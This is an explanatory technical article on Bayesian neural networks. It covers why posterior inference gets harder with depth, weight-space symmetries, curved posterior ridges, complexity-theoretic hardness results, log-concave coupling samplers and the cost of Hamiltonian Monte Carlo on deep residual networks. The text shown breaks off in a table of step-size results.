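# Depth in Bayesian neural networks: why inference scales badly, and the priors and inference methods meant to help

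## Bayesian neural networks and what counts as deep

A Bayesian neural network (BNN) is a neural network whose weights have a probability distribution instead of single values. Ordinary training looks for one setting of the weights that fits the data and discards the others, including many that fit about as well. A Bayesian treatment averages the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their probability. Advocates expect this to give better predictions, and probabilities that users can rely on where data are scarce. The average is hard to compute for networks in everyday use, which have many layers and millions of weights. For decades, most careful Bayesian work dealt with networks of one or two hidden layers.

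### A network, layer by layer

A feed-forward network turns an input into an output in stages. The input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. Every hidden layer forms weighted sums of the numbers it receives, adds a constant (the bias) to each sum, and applies a fixed non-linear function $\phi$ to each result. With $h_0 = x$ and $L$ hidden layers,

$$h_\ell = \phi(W_\ell h_{\ell-1} + b_\ell) \quad (\ell = 1,\dots,L), \qquad f_w(x) = W_{L+1}h_L + b_{L+1}.$$

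The entries of the matrices $W$ and the biases $b$ are the network's weights, and $w$ stands for all of them together. Each entry of $h_\ell$ is a unit. A common choice for $\phi$ is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), $\max(0,a)$, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Without a nonlinear $\phi$, any stack of layers would reduce to a single weighted sum.

Width is the number of units in a layer and depth is the number of layers, but papers count layers differently. *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (Arbel, Pitas and colleagues, 2023) counts only hidden layers. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* (2024) also counts the output layer, so its $M$-layer network has $M-1$ hidden layers. Adding layers quickly increases the number of weights. A network with 13 inputs, one hidden layer of 50 units and one output has 751 weights,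 and a second hidden layer of 50 units adds another 2,550.

### From prior to prediction

The prior, $p(w)$, is the distribution over weights assumed before seeing data. The usual choice is an independent Gaussian for every weight, centred on zero. The likelihood, $p(D\mid w)$, is the probability of the observed data $D$ if the weights were $w$. In regression it normally rests on the assumption that each target equals the network's output plus Gaussian noise. In classification the network has one output per class, and the softmax function converts these outputs into probabilities that sum to one. Bayes' rule combines prior and likelihood into the posterior, the distribution over weights after taking the data into account:

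$$p(w\mid D)=\frac{p(D\mid w)\,p(w)}{p(D)}, \qquad p(D)=\int p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\,dw.$$

For a new input $x_*$, the prediction is the posterior predictive, which averages the network's output over the posterior:

$$p(y_*\mid x_*,D)=\int p(y_*\mid x_*,w)\,p(w\mid D)\,dw.$$

Both integrals are over all the weights, so they have 751 dimensions for the small network above and millions for an image classifier. Neither has a closed form for a neural network.

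As a simple example of the averaging, suppose the network has only three possible weight settings and must output the probability that a scan shows a disease.

| Weight setting | Posterior probability | Predicted probability of disease |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.90 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.25 | 0.30 |

A method that keeps only the most probable setting, A, would predict 0.90. The posterior predictive is $0.40\times0.90 + 0.35\times0.20 + 0.25\times0.30 = 0.505$. The two predictions differ because 60 per cent of the posterior probability lies on settings that give a chance of disease of 0.30 or less. If A had a posterior probability of 0.98, averaging would barely change the prediction.

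The average would also be near one half if all three settings predicted about 0.5. Arbel and colleagues call that data (aleatoric) uncertainty. It comes from noise in the observations, so more data will not remove it. The disagreement in the table is model (epistemic) uncertainty, which shrinks as more data shift the posterior towards one setting. A single trained network cannot represent model uncertainty.

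### Two families of method

Sampling methods replace the predictive integral with an average over $S$ weight settings drawn from the posterior, $\frac{1}{S}\sum_s p(y_*\mid x_*,w^{(s)})$. Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC) draws these settings by a random walk through weight space. The algorithm proposes a move from the current weights, then accepts or rejects it by a rule that makes the walk's long-run distribution equal to the posterior. The rule needs only the ratio of two posterior densities, in which the intractable $p(D)$ cancels. Users discard the early part of the walk, known as burn-in, and average over the rest. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) uses gradients and simulated motion to make long moves, while stochastic-gradient MCMC estimates the gradients from small batches of data and gives up some exactness for speed. MCMC is attractive because a long enough run of a correct sampler gives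 the right answer, but nobody can tell in advance how long the run must be.

Variational inference turns the problem into optimisation. It starts from a simple family of distributions $q(w)$ and looks for the member closest to the posterior, measuring closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. That divergence contains the unknown $\log p(D)$, but this term is the same for every $q$, so minimising the divergence is equivalent to maximising the evidence lower bound (ELBO):

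$$\mathrm{ELBO}(q)=\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[\log p(D\mid w)\big]-\mathrm{KL}\big(q(w)\,\|\,p(w)\big).$$

The first term rewards fit to the data and the second penalises distance from the prior. Gradient methods much like those used in ordinary training can maximise the objective. The simplest family, the mean-field approximation, treats all weights as independent. Longer optimisation cannot bring the result closer to the posterior than the best member of the chosen family. The Laplace approximation, an older related method, places a Gaussian at a peak of the posterior and sets its spread from the curvature there.

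Comparisons usually also include a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) describes it as a strong baseline that is a valid approximation to the posterior only in special cases.

### How researchers judge the result

Accuracy is the share of test cases in which the class with the highest predicted probability is correct. Regression uses root mean squared error instead. Log-likelihood, sometimes called log predictive density, is the average logarithm of the probability (or density) that the model gave to the true answers, and higher is better. A confident mistake lowers it far more than a confident correct prediction raises it. In the toy case, if the scan shows no disease, setting A alone scores $\log 0.10 = -2.30$ and the average scores $\log 0.495 = -0.70$. If the disease is present, A scores $-0.11$ and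 the average scores $-0.68$.

Calibration error measures how far a model's stated confidence is from how often it is right. The usual version, expected calibration error, sorts test predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. It should be used alongside the other measures, because a model that always answers 0.5 on a problem with two equally common classes has no calibration error but can't tell the classes apart.

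All of these measures compare predictions with outcomes, and a method can score well on them without having found the posterior. To check whether it has, researchers run several MCMC chains from different starting points and see whether they agree. The standard diagnostic, $\hat{R}$, compares the variance of the pooled samples with the average variance within a single chain; values near 1 mean that one chain covers about the same range as all of them together. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) also compares the predictions of two methods, or of two sets of chains. Its agreement score is the fraction of test cases for which both give the same class the highest probability, while total variation compares the full set of class probabilities. Agreement is necessary but not conclusive, since every chain may have missed the same region.

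Papers on Bayesian neural networks often refer to a temperature $T$, which raises the posterior to the power $1/T$, giving $p_T(w\mid D)\propto\big(p(D\mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}$. Setting $T=1$ gives the ordinary Bayesian posterior, and $T$ below 1 sharpens the distribution. The cold posterior effect is the finding that predictions improve with $T$ below 1. Researchers dispute its cause and extent.

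### What "shallow" has meant

The field took shape in the early 1990s. In 1992, David MacKay approximated the posterior by a Gaussian around one good setting of the weights. The same year, Radford Neal showed in *Bayesian Training of Backpropagation Networks by the Hybrid Monte Carlo Method* that sampling with hybrid Monte Carlo (the older name for HMC) was also feasible and could approximate the true predictive distribution as closely as desired. In 1993, Hinton and van Camp introduced a forerunner of variational inference in *Keeping Neural Networks Simple by Minimizing the Description Length of the Weights*. They added Gaussian noise to the weights and adjusted its level during learning. Their network had one layer of non-linear hidden units, and because its outputs were linear, they could compute the derivatives exactly without sampling.

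Neal's 1995 doctoral thesis, *Bayesian Learning for Neural Networks*, identified two difficulties that still divide the subject. A prior over weights has no obvious relation to what is known about the problem, and integrating over the posterior takes heavy computation. Neal addressed the first with priors that reach sensible limits as the number of hidden units grows, and the second with HMC, which outperformed simple random walks. Large networks gave good results on small data sets, and he concluded that a Bayesian need not restrict a network's complexity to suit the amount of data.

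"Large" in that argument meant wide. There was some theoretical support for stopping at one hidden layer, because such a network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region if it has enough units. But Arbel and colleagues point out that the number of units needed may grow exponentially with the number of inputs, and that adding layers is often a more efficient way to gain the same flexibility. Neal's thesis also covers priors for networks with several hidden layers.

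The habit of testing on shallow networks comes largely from a later benchmark. In *Probabilistic Backpropagation for Scalable Learning of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Hernández-Lobato and Adams (2015) proposed a fast method that keeps one Gaussian per weight and passes means and variances forward through the layers. They tested it on ten regression data sets, ranging from 308 cases on yacht hydrodynamics to 515,345 songs whose release year had to be predicted. The network had one hidden layer of 50 units, or 100 for the two largest sets. For most sets, they repeated the experiment on 20 random 90/10 training and test splits. They also tried up to four hidden layers, and their method usually did best with two.

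Other papers reused the set-up, which made new methods easy to compare with old ones. *Model Selection in Bayesian Neural Networks via Horseshoe Priors* (Ghosh and Doshi-Velez, 2017) followed the same protocol and reported results on handwritten digits from networks with two hidden layers of up to 1,200 units each. Its equations allow any number of layers, as equations in this field generally do, so a method's definition is a poor guide to the depth at which it has been tested.

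### Networks of 18 layers and more

Plain stacks of layers become hard to train as they grow, and most very deep networks rely on residual connections, also known as skip connections. A residual block adds its input to its output,

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + F(h_{\ell-1}),$$

where $F$ stands for one or more ordinary layers. If $F$ contributes nothing, the block simply passes its input on, so an added block need not damage what earlier layers have computed. The gradient also gains a direct path backwards that does not go through the weights in $F$. Networks built this way carry the name ResNet, followed by a layer count.

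Researchers have since applied Bayesian methods to such networks. Izmailov and colleagues ran HMC, using the full training set for every gradient, on a 20-layer residual network that sorts the small photographs in the CIFAR-10 data set into ten classes. Sommer and Rügamer list more recent sampling results for an 18-layer residual network, a vision transformer and a language model, Llama 3, although the sampler covered only a small part of Llama 3's weights. These efforts differ a good deal in how closely they follow the exact posterior, and even a determined attempt at exactness may involve a compromise. In *MCMC Training of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Neal (2022) trained a network with seven hidden layers, 239,370 weights and many connections that skip layers on CIFAR-10. The run took 11 days on one graphics processor. He used an inexact sampler for the first 300 of its 500 iterations, reasoning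 that the chain had not yet reached the posterior anyway.

Reported success with deep BNNs can therefore mean any of three things, and a method may achieve one without the others. One is that the method can run on a deep network in acceptable time and memory, as several methods do in the cases above.

In the 20-layer experiment, HMC came closest to giving consistent predictions, but its chains did not fully explore the network's posterior over weights. About 91 per cent of the predicted probabilities had an $\hat{R}$ below 1.1. However, $\hat{R}$ was very large for some individual weights, so the chains were sampling from different parts of weight space while making similar predictions. One HMC chain favoured the same class as the other two combined on 94.0 per cent of test images. The figure was 91.5 per cent for a deep ensemble of 50 networks and 88.8 per cent for mean-field variational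 inference.

Approximating the posterior more closely does not reliably improve predictions. The best stochastic-gradient sampler that Izmailov and colleagues tried equalled HMC's accuracy of 89.6 per cent, but agreed with HMC on only 92.7 per cent of images. On artificially corrupted versions of the same photographs, mean-field variational inference overtook HMC, classifying 75.4 per cent correctly against HMC's 70.9 per cent, even though it matched HMC least closely of the Bayesian methods.

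## Why the posterior over the weights is hard to compute

In the 20-layer experiment, the HMC chains gave similar predictions but did not cover the posterior over the weights. Several obstacles contribute to this, and extra layers worsen some more than others. Depth quickly adds dimensions and equivalent weight settings, but the posterior's shape, which depth distorts directly, is a bigger obstacle than either. Complexity theory also implies that no method can be fast on every problem, although much of that theory already applies to networks with one hidden layer.

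### An integral with one dimension per weight

With a grid of ten values per weight, computing the normalising constant $p(D)$, also called the evidence, would take $10^{751}$ evaluations for the 751-weight network described earlier, and $10^{3301}$ with a second hidden layer. Averaging the likelihood over random draws from the prior avoids the grid, but nearly every draw fits the data so badly that it adds almost nothing to the average.

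The integral can be computed exactly, even in high dimension, when the logarithm of likelihood times prior is quadratic in the weights, as in linear regression with Gaussian noise and a Gaussian prior. The posterior is then Gaussian, and matrix algebra gives the evidence. Networks lose this property because weights in different layers multiply each other. *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025) shows the effect in deep linear networks, which are stacks of weight matrices with no non-linear function between them. With $L$ matrices, the negative log-likelihood is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the weights. Two matrices already give a quartic, for which the Gaussian formula fails, even though the network can represent the same functions as a single matrix if its middle layer is wide enough.

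The tutorial *Hands-on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2020) likewise attributes the difficulty to the combination of many dimensions and a highly non-convex posterior. MCMC and variational inference don't need to know the evidence $p(D)$, but they still have to find where in weight space the probability lies. Anyone who wants the evidence itself, for instance to choose a prior variance or a number of layers, has to approximate it.

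### Equivalent weight settings

Many weight settings define the same function. Swapping two units in a hidden layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the output unchanged. If the units use tanh, an S-shaped function with $\tanh(-a)=-\tanh(a)$, reversing the sign of every weight into and out of a unit, including its bias, also leaves the output unchanged. A layer of 20 tanh units therefore has $20!\times2^{20}\approx2.55\times10^{24}$ equivalent settings, and a network with six such layers has about $2.8\times10^{146}$. Independent Gaussian priors centred on zero, with one variance for each layer's weights, give all equivalent settings the same prior density, so the posterior repeats itself that many times.

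The copies do not harm predictions. If we divide weight space into regions that each contain one copy of every function, the average prediction is the same in every region, so a chain that explores one region thoroughly gives the same average prediction as one that visits them all.

Convergence checks on the weights, however, stop working. Suppose a weight stays near $+1$ in one chain and near $-1$ in another, with a standard deviation of 0.1 in both. The pooled variance is about 1.01 and the variance within each chain is 0.01, so $\hat{R}$ is about 10, which normally indicates a complete failure to converge. Yet each chain may have sampled its own copy perfectly. This is one reason to compute $\hat{R}$ on predictions too, as Izmailov and colleagues did.

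Chains can agree on predictions and still all be wrong, so Piccioli, Troiani and Zdeborová (2023) propose a stricter test of convergence in *Gibbs Sampling the Posterior of Neural Networks*. They draw the weights of a "teacher" network from the prior, use that network to generate the labels, and start one chain at the teacher's weights. Those weights are an exact draw from the posterior, because the weights and labels came from their joint distribution. A second chain, started as usual, cannot have converged until its statistics match those of the first. The test gives only a lower bound on the time needed to converge, and it requires synthetic labels.

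An approximation with a single peak cannot represent all the copies well. A Gaussian spread over two sign-reversed copies has its mean near zero, where the unit has no effect. A Gaussian placed on one copy can still predict well, but it misses the probability in the others. Even a perfect fit to one copy would underestimate the log evidence by 56 for one layer of 20 tanh units, and by 337 for six such layers.

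ReLU units have a continuous symmetry instead of the sign reversal. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and bias by any $c>0$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $c$, leaves the function unchanged. Each unit adds a curve of equivalent settings, so six layers of 20 units give a 120-dimensional family. The likelihood is constant across this family, but the Gaussian prior is not, because it favours incoming and outgoing weights of similar overall size. A sampler doesn't need to visit separate copies of a region, but it has to move along these curves to represent even one region properly.

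Sheinkman and Wade (2025), in *The Architecture and Evaluation of Bayesian Neural Networks*, fitted networks of up to six layers of 20 ReLU or sigmoid units. They say MCMC needs so much computation partly because the data cannot single out one weight setting and the posterior has many peaks. Some of those peaks are not copies of one another. In *Calculating layers in a Neural Net*, a discussion on the forum of the statistical software Stan, a practitioner who had used networks in Neal's style recalls that even long chains tended to end in different peaks. He accepted this until the peaks gave different predictions, and then he switched to Gaussian processes.

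### A long, curved ridge

The simplest deep network shows how multiplying weights shapes the posterior. Take a chain with one weight per layer and no non-linear function, $f(x)=w_L\cdots w_2w_1x$. Suppose there are $n$ observations at $x=1$ whose targets average 1, with noise variance $\sigma^2$, and that every weight has a Gaussian prior with variance 1. Up to a constant, the negative log-posterior is

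$$U(w)=\frac{n}{2\sigma^2}\,(w_L\cdots w_1-1)^2+\frac12\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}w_\ell^2 .$$

With two weights, the data determine only their product. The best-fitting settings satisfy $w_1w_2=1$, a hyperbola with one branch through $(1,1)$, $(2,\tfrac12)$ and $(4,\tfrac14)$ and a mirror-image branch through $(-1,-1)$. The posterior is a narrow ridge along these curves that fades where the weights are large, because the prior penalises them. A ReLU unit with one incoming and one outgoing weight has the same kind of ridge.

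The matrix of second derivatives of $U$ measures the curvature. Changing $w_\ell$ slightly changes the product at the rate $1/w_\ell$ when the product is 1, so at any point on the ridge

$$H=\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\,gg^{\top}+I,\qquad g=\Big(\frac1{w_1},\dots,\frac1{w_L}\Big).$$

The curvature is $1+\frac{n}{\sigma^2}\sum_\ell 1/w_\ell^2$ in the direction $g$, across the ridge, and 1 in the other $L-1$ directions. At $w=(1,\dots,1)$ the sum equals $L$, so the condition number (the largest curvature divided by the smallest) is $1+nL/\sigma^2$. With 100 observations and $\sigma=0.1$, the condition number is 20,001 for two layers and 200,001 for twenty.

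These figures understate the problem, because the balanced point is the gentlest place on the ridge. When the product of the weights is 1, the sum of $1/w_\ell^2$ cannot fall below $L$, and it grows as the weights become unequal. For two layers and the same data:

| Point on the ridge | Curvature across the ridge | Largest stable HMC step | Posterior density relative to (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
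| (1, 1) | 20,001 | 0.0141 | 1 |
| (2, 1/2) | 42,501 | 0.0097 | 0.32 |
| (4, 1/4) | 160,626 | 0.0050 | 0.0009 |

HMC's simulated motion becomes unstable when the step size exceeds 2 divided by the square root of the curvature. A step of 0.014 works at $(1,1)$ but fails at $(4,\tfrac14)$, and a step small enough for $(4,\tfrac14)$ requires nearly three times as many steps everywhere else. Rescaling the axes does not solve this, because the steep direction turns from the diagonal at $(1,1)$ to within four degrees of the $w_2$ axis at $(4,\tfrac14)$. The sampler seldom gets that far out with a prior variance of 1, but it would do so more often with a wider prior.

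The bend also makes the Laplace approximation inaccurate. The posterior's peak lies just inside $(1,1)$, and a Gaussian fitted there has a standard deviation of about 0.7 along the ridge. Moving one standard deviation in a straight line leads to about $(1.5,0.5)$, where the product is 0.75, although the data constrain it to within about 0.01 of 1. The average prediction over the whole Gaussian is also about 0.75. The approximation therefore predicts worse than the single best setting, even though it matches the posterior's location and local curvature.

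Larger networks show the same pattern. Miani, Roy and Hauberg (2024), in *Bayes without Underfitting*, trace the poor fit of common Gaussian approximations to directions in weight space along which small moves leave every training prediction unchanged. A network with 3,301 weights and 500 single-output training cases has at least 2,801 such directions. Approximations that ignore correlations between weights do not align with these directions, so they spread probability onto settings that fit badly. In the remaining directions, the condition number of the curvature matrix that Miani and colleagues use easily exceeds a million. Reichlin, Vasco and Kragic (2025), in *Walking on the Fiber*, describe good settings as a connected, curved set with far fewer dimensions than the weight space, and argue that no single Gaussian can follow it.

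Away from the ridge, gradients grow rapidly with depth. If every weight equals 3, the slope of $\frac12(w_L\cdots w_1-1)^2$ with respect to one weight is 2 for one layer, 24 for two, 234 for three and 176,904 for six. This growth is a problem for Langevin samplers, which take a small gradient step and then add random noise. Hitchcock and Hoogland note that the standard convergence guarantees assume the gradient grows no faster than linearly, a condition that linear networks with two or more layers violate. When the gradient grows faster, the basic algorithm can overshoot further at each step and diverge. An accept/reject test prevents the divergence, but the sampler may then reject nearly every move and stay where it is.

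A sampler that fails to cover the whole posterior can still be useful near one solution. Hitchcock and Hoogland tested this on deep linear networks, for which theory gives the exact rate at which the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the permitted error falls. In the chain above, that volume shrinks like the square root of the permitted error at any depth, whereas around an isolated peak it would shrink like the error to the power $L/2$. Stochastic-gradient samplers recovered useful information about such rates in networks with up to about 100 million weights, though no current theory explains why they work this well.

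### What the hardness results prove

Complexity theory studies how the time needed to solve the worst case of a problem grows with the problem's size. An algorithm counts as fast if this time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size, which is called polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers think none exists.

Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete*, study the problem of deciding whether a network has weights that bring its training error down to a given threshold. They prove that this is as hard as deciding whether a polynomial in many variables with integer coefficients has a real root, which is NP-hard and probably harder than any problem in NP. Their result holds even for one hidden layer of ReLU units, two inputs, two outputs and a threshold of zero.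 With a single output, the training problem is NP-complete. Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow (2021), in *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete*, had already proved that training is as hard as the polynomial problem for networks with specially designed patterns of connections. For non-algebraic activation functions such as tanh, there might be no algorithm that always solves the training problem, according to the survey *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024).

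These theorems are about the hardest data sets. If a network has more hidden units than data points, and no input appears with two different labels, an exact fit always exists. Bertschinger and colleagues note that their result has no direct implications for accuracy on new data and does not rule out good heuristics. Gradient descent, for example, routinely trains networks with millions of units.

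The posterior concentrates on the best-fitting weights as the assumed noise shrinks, so a sampler that was fast for every data set and every noise level would also find near-perfect fits wherever they existed. Piccioli and colleagues describe sampling the weight posterior as NP-hard in general. Dagum and Luby proved in 1993 that even approximating a conditional probability to within any fixed error below one half is NP-hard in belief networks, which link discrete variables through a directed graph. Their theorem covers arbitrary graphs, so it does not show that the posterior for an ordinary data set is hard to approximate.

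Depth makes a clearer difference when the data come from an unknown network and the task is to predict its outputs. *Hardness of Noise-Free Learning for Two-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks* (Chen, Gollakota and colleagues, 2022) studies this task with Gaussian inputs and no noise. It proves that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn every ReLU network with two hidden layers to small squared error, unless the cryptographic problem of learning with rounding is much easier than experts believe. A second theorem doesn't need this assumption, but it covers only methods that rely on approximate averages over the data, as almost all learning methods with proven guarantees do.

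Networks with one hidden layer can also be hard to learn. *Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Learning One-Layer Neural Networks using Gradient Descent* (2020) proves that gradient descent on the usual losses cannot learn all such networks in polynomial time. Other algorithms can if the weights satisfy extra conditions, but Chen and colleagues list the general case as open. Depth makes the clearest difference when the learner can choose inputs and see the network's outputs. In that setting, an efficient algorithm exists for one hidden layer, but under standard cryptographic assumptions, none exists for networks beyond some fixed depth.

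A fast and accurate posterior sampler could be used to learn the true network, provided the prior gave enough probability to networks close to it. Under such a prior, the proofs that some networks are hard to learn therefore imply that sampling is hard too. However, the networks in these proofs encode parity checks and cryptographic functions, and real data such as photographs or housing records may not involve anything similar.

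Experiments on less contrived problems are more encouraging. *Kernel Renormalization in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks* (2026) reports that general guarantees on how long MCMC must run are already uninformative at about 100 dimensions, but it found sampling feasible for deep non-linear networks on several data sets. It describes 10,000 units per layer with 10,000 training examples as within reach. It also found that some chains looked stable while stuck in a temporary state, and that escaping such a state can take exponentially long.

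### A fast sampler for one hidden layer

Sampling can be provably fast for a restricted class of networks. The proof relies on log-concave distributions, whose log-density never curves upwards. These distributions have no separate peaks, and several MCMC algorithms provably sample them in polynomial time. A network's posterior is not log-concave, but *Log-Concave Coupling for Sampling Neural Net Posteriors* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) shows how to build it from log-concave parts, sampling one unit at a time. *Rapid Bayesian Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling* (McDonald and Barron, 2024) treats all the units together.

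Their network is $f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}c_k\psi(w_k\cdot x)$, with $K$ hidden units, $d$ inputs, fixed outer weights $c_k=\pm V/K$ and a smooth activation $\psi$ such as tanh. The prior is uniform over weight vectors whose absolute values sum to at most 1. Write $z_{ik}=w_k\cdot x_i$ for the input to unit $k$ on observation $i$, and $a_{ik}=u_k\cdot x_i$ for the rate at which that input changes when the weights move in a direction $u$. With $r_i$ for the error on observation $i$ and $\beta$ for the weight given to the data (the inverse noise variance in ordinary regression), the second derivative of the log-posterior in the direction $u$ is

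$$-\beta\sum_i\Big(\sum_k c_k\,a_{ik}\,\psi'(z_{ik})\Big)^2+\beta\sum_{i,k} r_i\,c_k\,a_{ik}^2\,\psi''(z_{ik}) .$$

The first term is never positive. The second can be, which is why the posterior can have several peaks.

To cancel the second term, McDonald and Barron introduce an auxiliary variable $\xi_{i,k}$ for every observation and unit, drawn from a Gaussian with mean $z_{ik}$ and variance $1/\rho$. Conditioning on $\xi$ adds $-\rho\sum_{i,k}a_{ik}^2$ to the second derivative. This has the same form as the second term, so a large enough $\rho$ outweighs that term and makes the distribution of $w$ given $\xi$ log-concave. The distribution of $\xi$ must be log-concave too. They restrict $\xi$ to a very likely region and prove that its distribution is then log-concave when $Kd\ge C(\beta n)^2$ and $K$ is not too large relative to $\beta n$, where $C$ depends on the activation function,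 the range of the targets and $V$. The algorithm samples $\xi$ and then $w$ given $\xi$, without having to jump between peaks.

With 1,000 observations and $\beta=1$, the size condition requires $C$ million weights. Repeating the input variables can add enough weights without changing which functions the network can represent, but it changes the prior on the original weights. McDonald and Barron suspect that $Kd\ge C\beta n$ would be enough but could not prove it.

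Fast sampling also does not guarantee accurate predictions. The accuracy bounds hold for a prior on a grid of weight values, under settings that the fast-sampling proof does not cover. McDonald (2025), in *Computation and Estimation for Neural Networks via Log-Concave Coupling*, leaves combining the two results as an open problem. He also explains that even a combined result would not break cryptography, because the method excludes ReLU and its smooth networks cannot approximate the hard functions more closely than some fixed error.

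The proof does not extend to a second hidden layer, because it requires the likelihood to depend on the weights through linear combinations of known inputs. A second layer's inputs are the outputs of the first, which depend on unknown weights. In the two-weight chain, centring the auxiliary variable $\xi$ on $w_2w_1$ adds $-\frac{\rho}{2}(\xi-w_2w_1)^2$ to the log-density. At $w_1=w_2=0$ this term curves upwards at rate $\rho|\xi|$ along one of the diagonals, so increasing $\rho$ makes the unwanted upward curvature stronger. The one-layer theorem avoids this kind of product by fixing the outer weights.

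Treating the hidden activations as random variables avoids the product but changes the model. Piccioli and colleagues add Gaussian noise before and after every activation function. Given the activations, each layer's weights have a Gaussian distribution, and a Gibbs sampler can update the weights and activations in turn for any number of layers. They have no proof that it converges in polynomial time. Reducing the added noise brings the model closer to an ordinary network, but it also makes each variable depend more strongly on its neighbours, which slows the sampler.

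## Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and its cost in deep networks

HMC works on the original network, with no added noise at the hidden layers, and researchers use it as a reference for methods that need less computation. Nobody has proved that it converges quickly on deep networks. A single sample from one can take tens of thousands of passes through the training data.

### One iteration of the algorithm

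*MCMC using Hamiltonian dynamics* (Neal, 2011) compares Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to a puck sliding without friction over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the weight vector $w$, and the surface's height is $U(w)=-\log p(D\mid w)-\log p(w)$, which is low where the posterior density is high. The algorithm adds a momentum vector $m$, with one entry per weight, and defines the total energy as $H(w,m)=U(w)+\tfrac12\|m\|^2$.

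Each iteration starts by drawing a new momentum from a standard Gaussian. It then simulates the puck's motion in many small steps of size $\epsilon$, using the leapfrog method:

$$m \leftarrow m-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\epsilon\, m,\qquad m\leftarrow m-\tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\nabla U(w).$$

The final weights $w'$ and momentum $m'$ form a proposal, which the algorithm accepts with probability

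$$\min\{1,\ \exp(H(w,m)-H(w',m'))\}.$$

If it rejects the proposal, it keeps the old weights and counts them again in the average.

Exact motion would conserve the total energy, so the algorithm would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps conserve it only approximately. In one of Neal's examples, the energy ends 0.41 too high, so the acceptance probability is $e^{-0.41}=0.66$. The acceptance test needs no other correction because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume in the joint space of weights and momenta. Each iteration also needs a new momentum. Without it, the total energy would stay nearly constant, and the chain could never reach weights so improbable that their potential energy exceeds that level.

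Because the puck keeps its momentum, it can travel a long way in one direction, whereas a random walk keeps doubling back. For a Gaussian posterior with standard deviation $\alpha$ in every direction, each weight swings back and forth with period $2\pi\alpha$. After a quarter of a period, at time $\pi\alpha/2$, its position depends only on the random initial momentum, so one trajectory of that length gives an independent sample.

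### Why the steps must be small

The largest curvature limits the step size, as in the curved-ridge example. For a Gaussian, the limit is twice the standard deviation in the narrowest direction. Neal's example has two variables with standard deviation 1 and correlation 0.95, so the standard deviation in the narrowest direction is 0.22, and the simulation becomes unstable at a step size of about 0.45.

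Because the same step size applies in every direction, the steps are too short for the widest direction by a factor proportional to the square root of the condition number (*Selecting the Metric in Hamiltonian Monte Carlo*, 2019). In the chain with one weight per layer, the directions along the ridge have a standard deviation of about 1 near the balanced point, so a quarter-period of motion along them lasts about $\pi/2$. Even at the largest stable step, a quarter-period takes at least 111 steps with two layers and 351 with twenty.

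The step size also has to shrink as the number of weights grows, because errors in the energy accumulate across them. For smooth posteriors made up of $d$ independent, identical dimensions, the step should in theory shrink like $d^{-1/4}$, with an ideal acceptance rate of about 65 per cent. *Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on ReLU Neural Networks is Inefficient* shows that HMC does worse on ReLU networks, because the gradient jumps whenever a unit switches on or off during a trajectory. A leapfrog step that crosses such a point typically has an energy error proportional to $\epsilon$, instead of the usual $\epsilon^3$. HMC still samples the right distribution, but in a simplified model with these jumps the step has to shrink like $d^{-1/2}$. Multiplying the number of weights by 16 would halve the step in the smooth case and quarter it in the model with jumps.

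Each leapfrog step also requires a full pass through the training set (one epoch), because the gradient of $U$ contains one term for each training example. A small batch gives only a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the noise disturbs the energy that the simulation should conserve. The accept/reject test would then reject more proposals, and without the test the chain would sample a distorted posterior. Extra layers increase the computation in each pass and can also increase the number of passes.

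### The 2021 reference run

Izmailov and colleagues set out to approximate a modern network's posterior as accurately as possible, whatever the cost. They made several changes to the usual 20-layer residual network and its training:

- They replaced batch normalisation, which makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch, with a method that treats each image separately.
- They replaced ReLU with Swish, a smooth function of similar shape, which raised acceptance rates.
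- They left out data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly altered copies of the images, because it has no clear interpretation as a likelihood.

They kept 40,960 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images so that they could divide them evenly among 512 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's machine-learning chips.

The prior variance was $1/5$, so the prior standard deviation was $\alpha=0.447$. Izmailov and colleagues set the trajectory length to $\pi\alpha/2$, the quarter-period for a Gaussian as wide as the prior. With a step size of $10^{-5}$, the number of steps per sample was

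$$\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{\sqrt{1/5}}{10^{-5}}\approx 70{,}248.$$

Each of the three chains produced 290 samples, of which 50 were discarded as burn-in and 240 were kept. The run took $3\times290\times70{,}248\approx61$ million epochs. The deep ensemble in the comparison, 50 networks trained for 500 epochs each, took 25,000 epochs, about 2,400 times fewer. One HMC sample took roughly an hour, so the experiment needed about 12 days even with all three chains running in parallel.

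The rule for trajectory length assumes that the data leave most weights about as uncertain as the prior does. The samples supported this assumption, since most weights had a standard deviation close to the prior's. Under the rule, a narrower prior also requires fewer steps per sample. For a network classifying IMDB film reviews, a prior variance of $1/40$ reduced the number to 24,836.

To choose the step size, Izmailov and colleagues ran 50 iterations at each of four values. They calculated acceptance probabilities but accepted every proposal. The second column of the table gives the number of steps needed to cover the main run's trajectory length.

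| Step size | Steps per sample | Average acceptance probability | Log-likelihood of averaged predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1\times10^{-5}$ | 70,248 | 72.2% | −0.331 |
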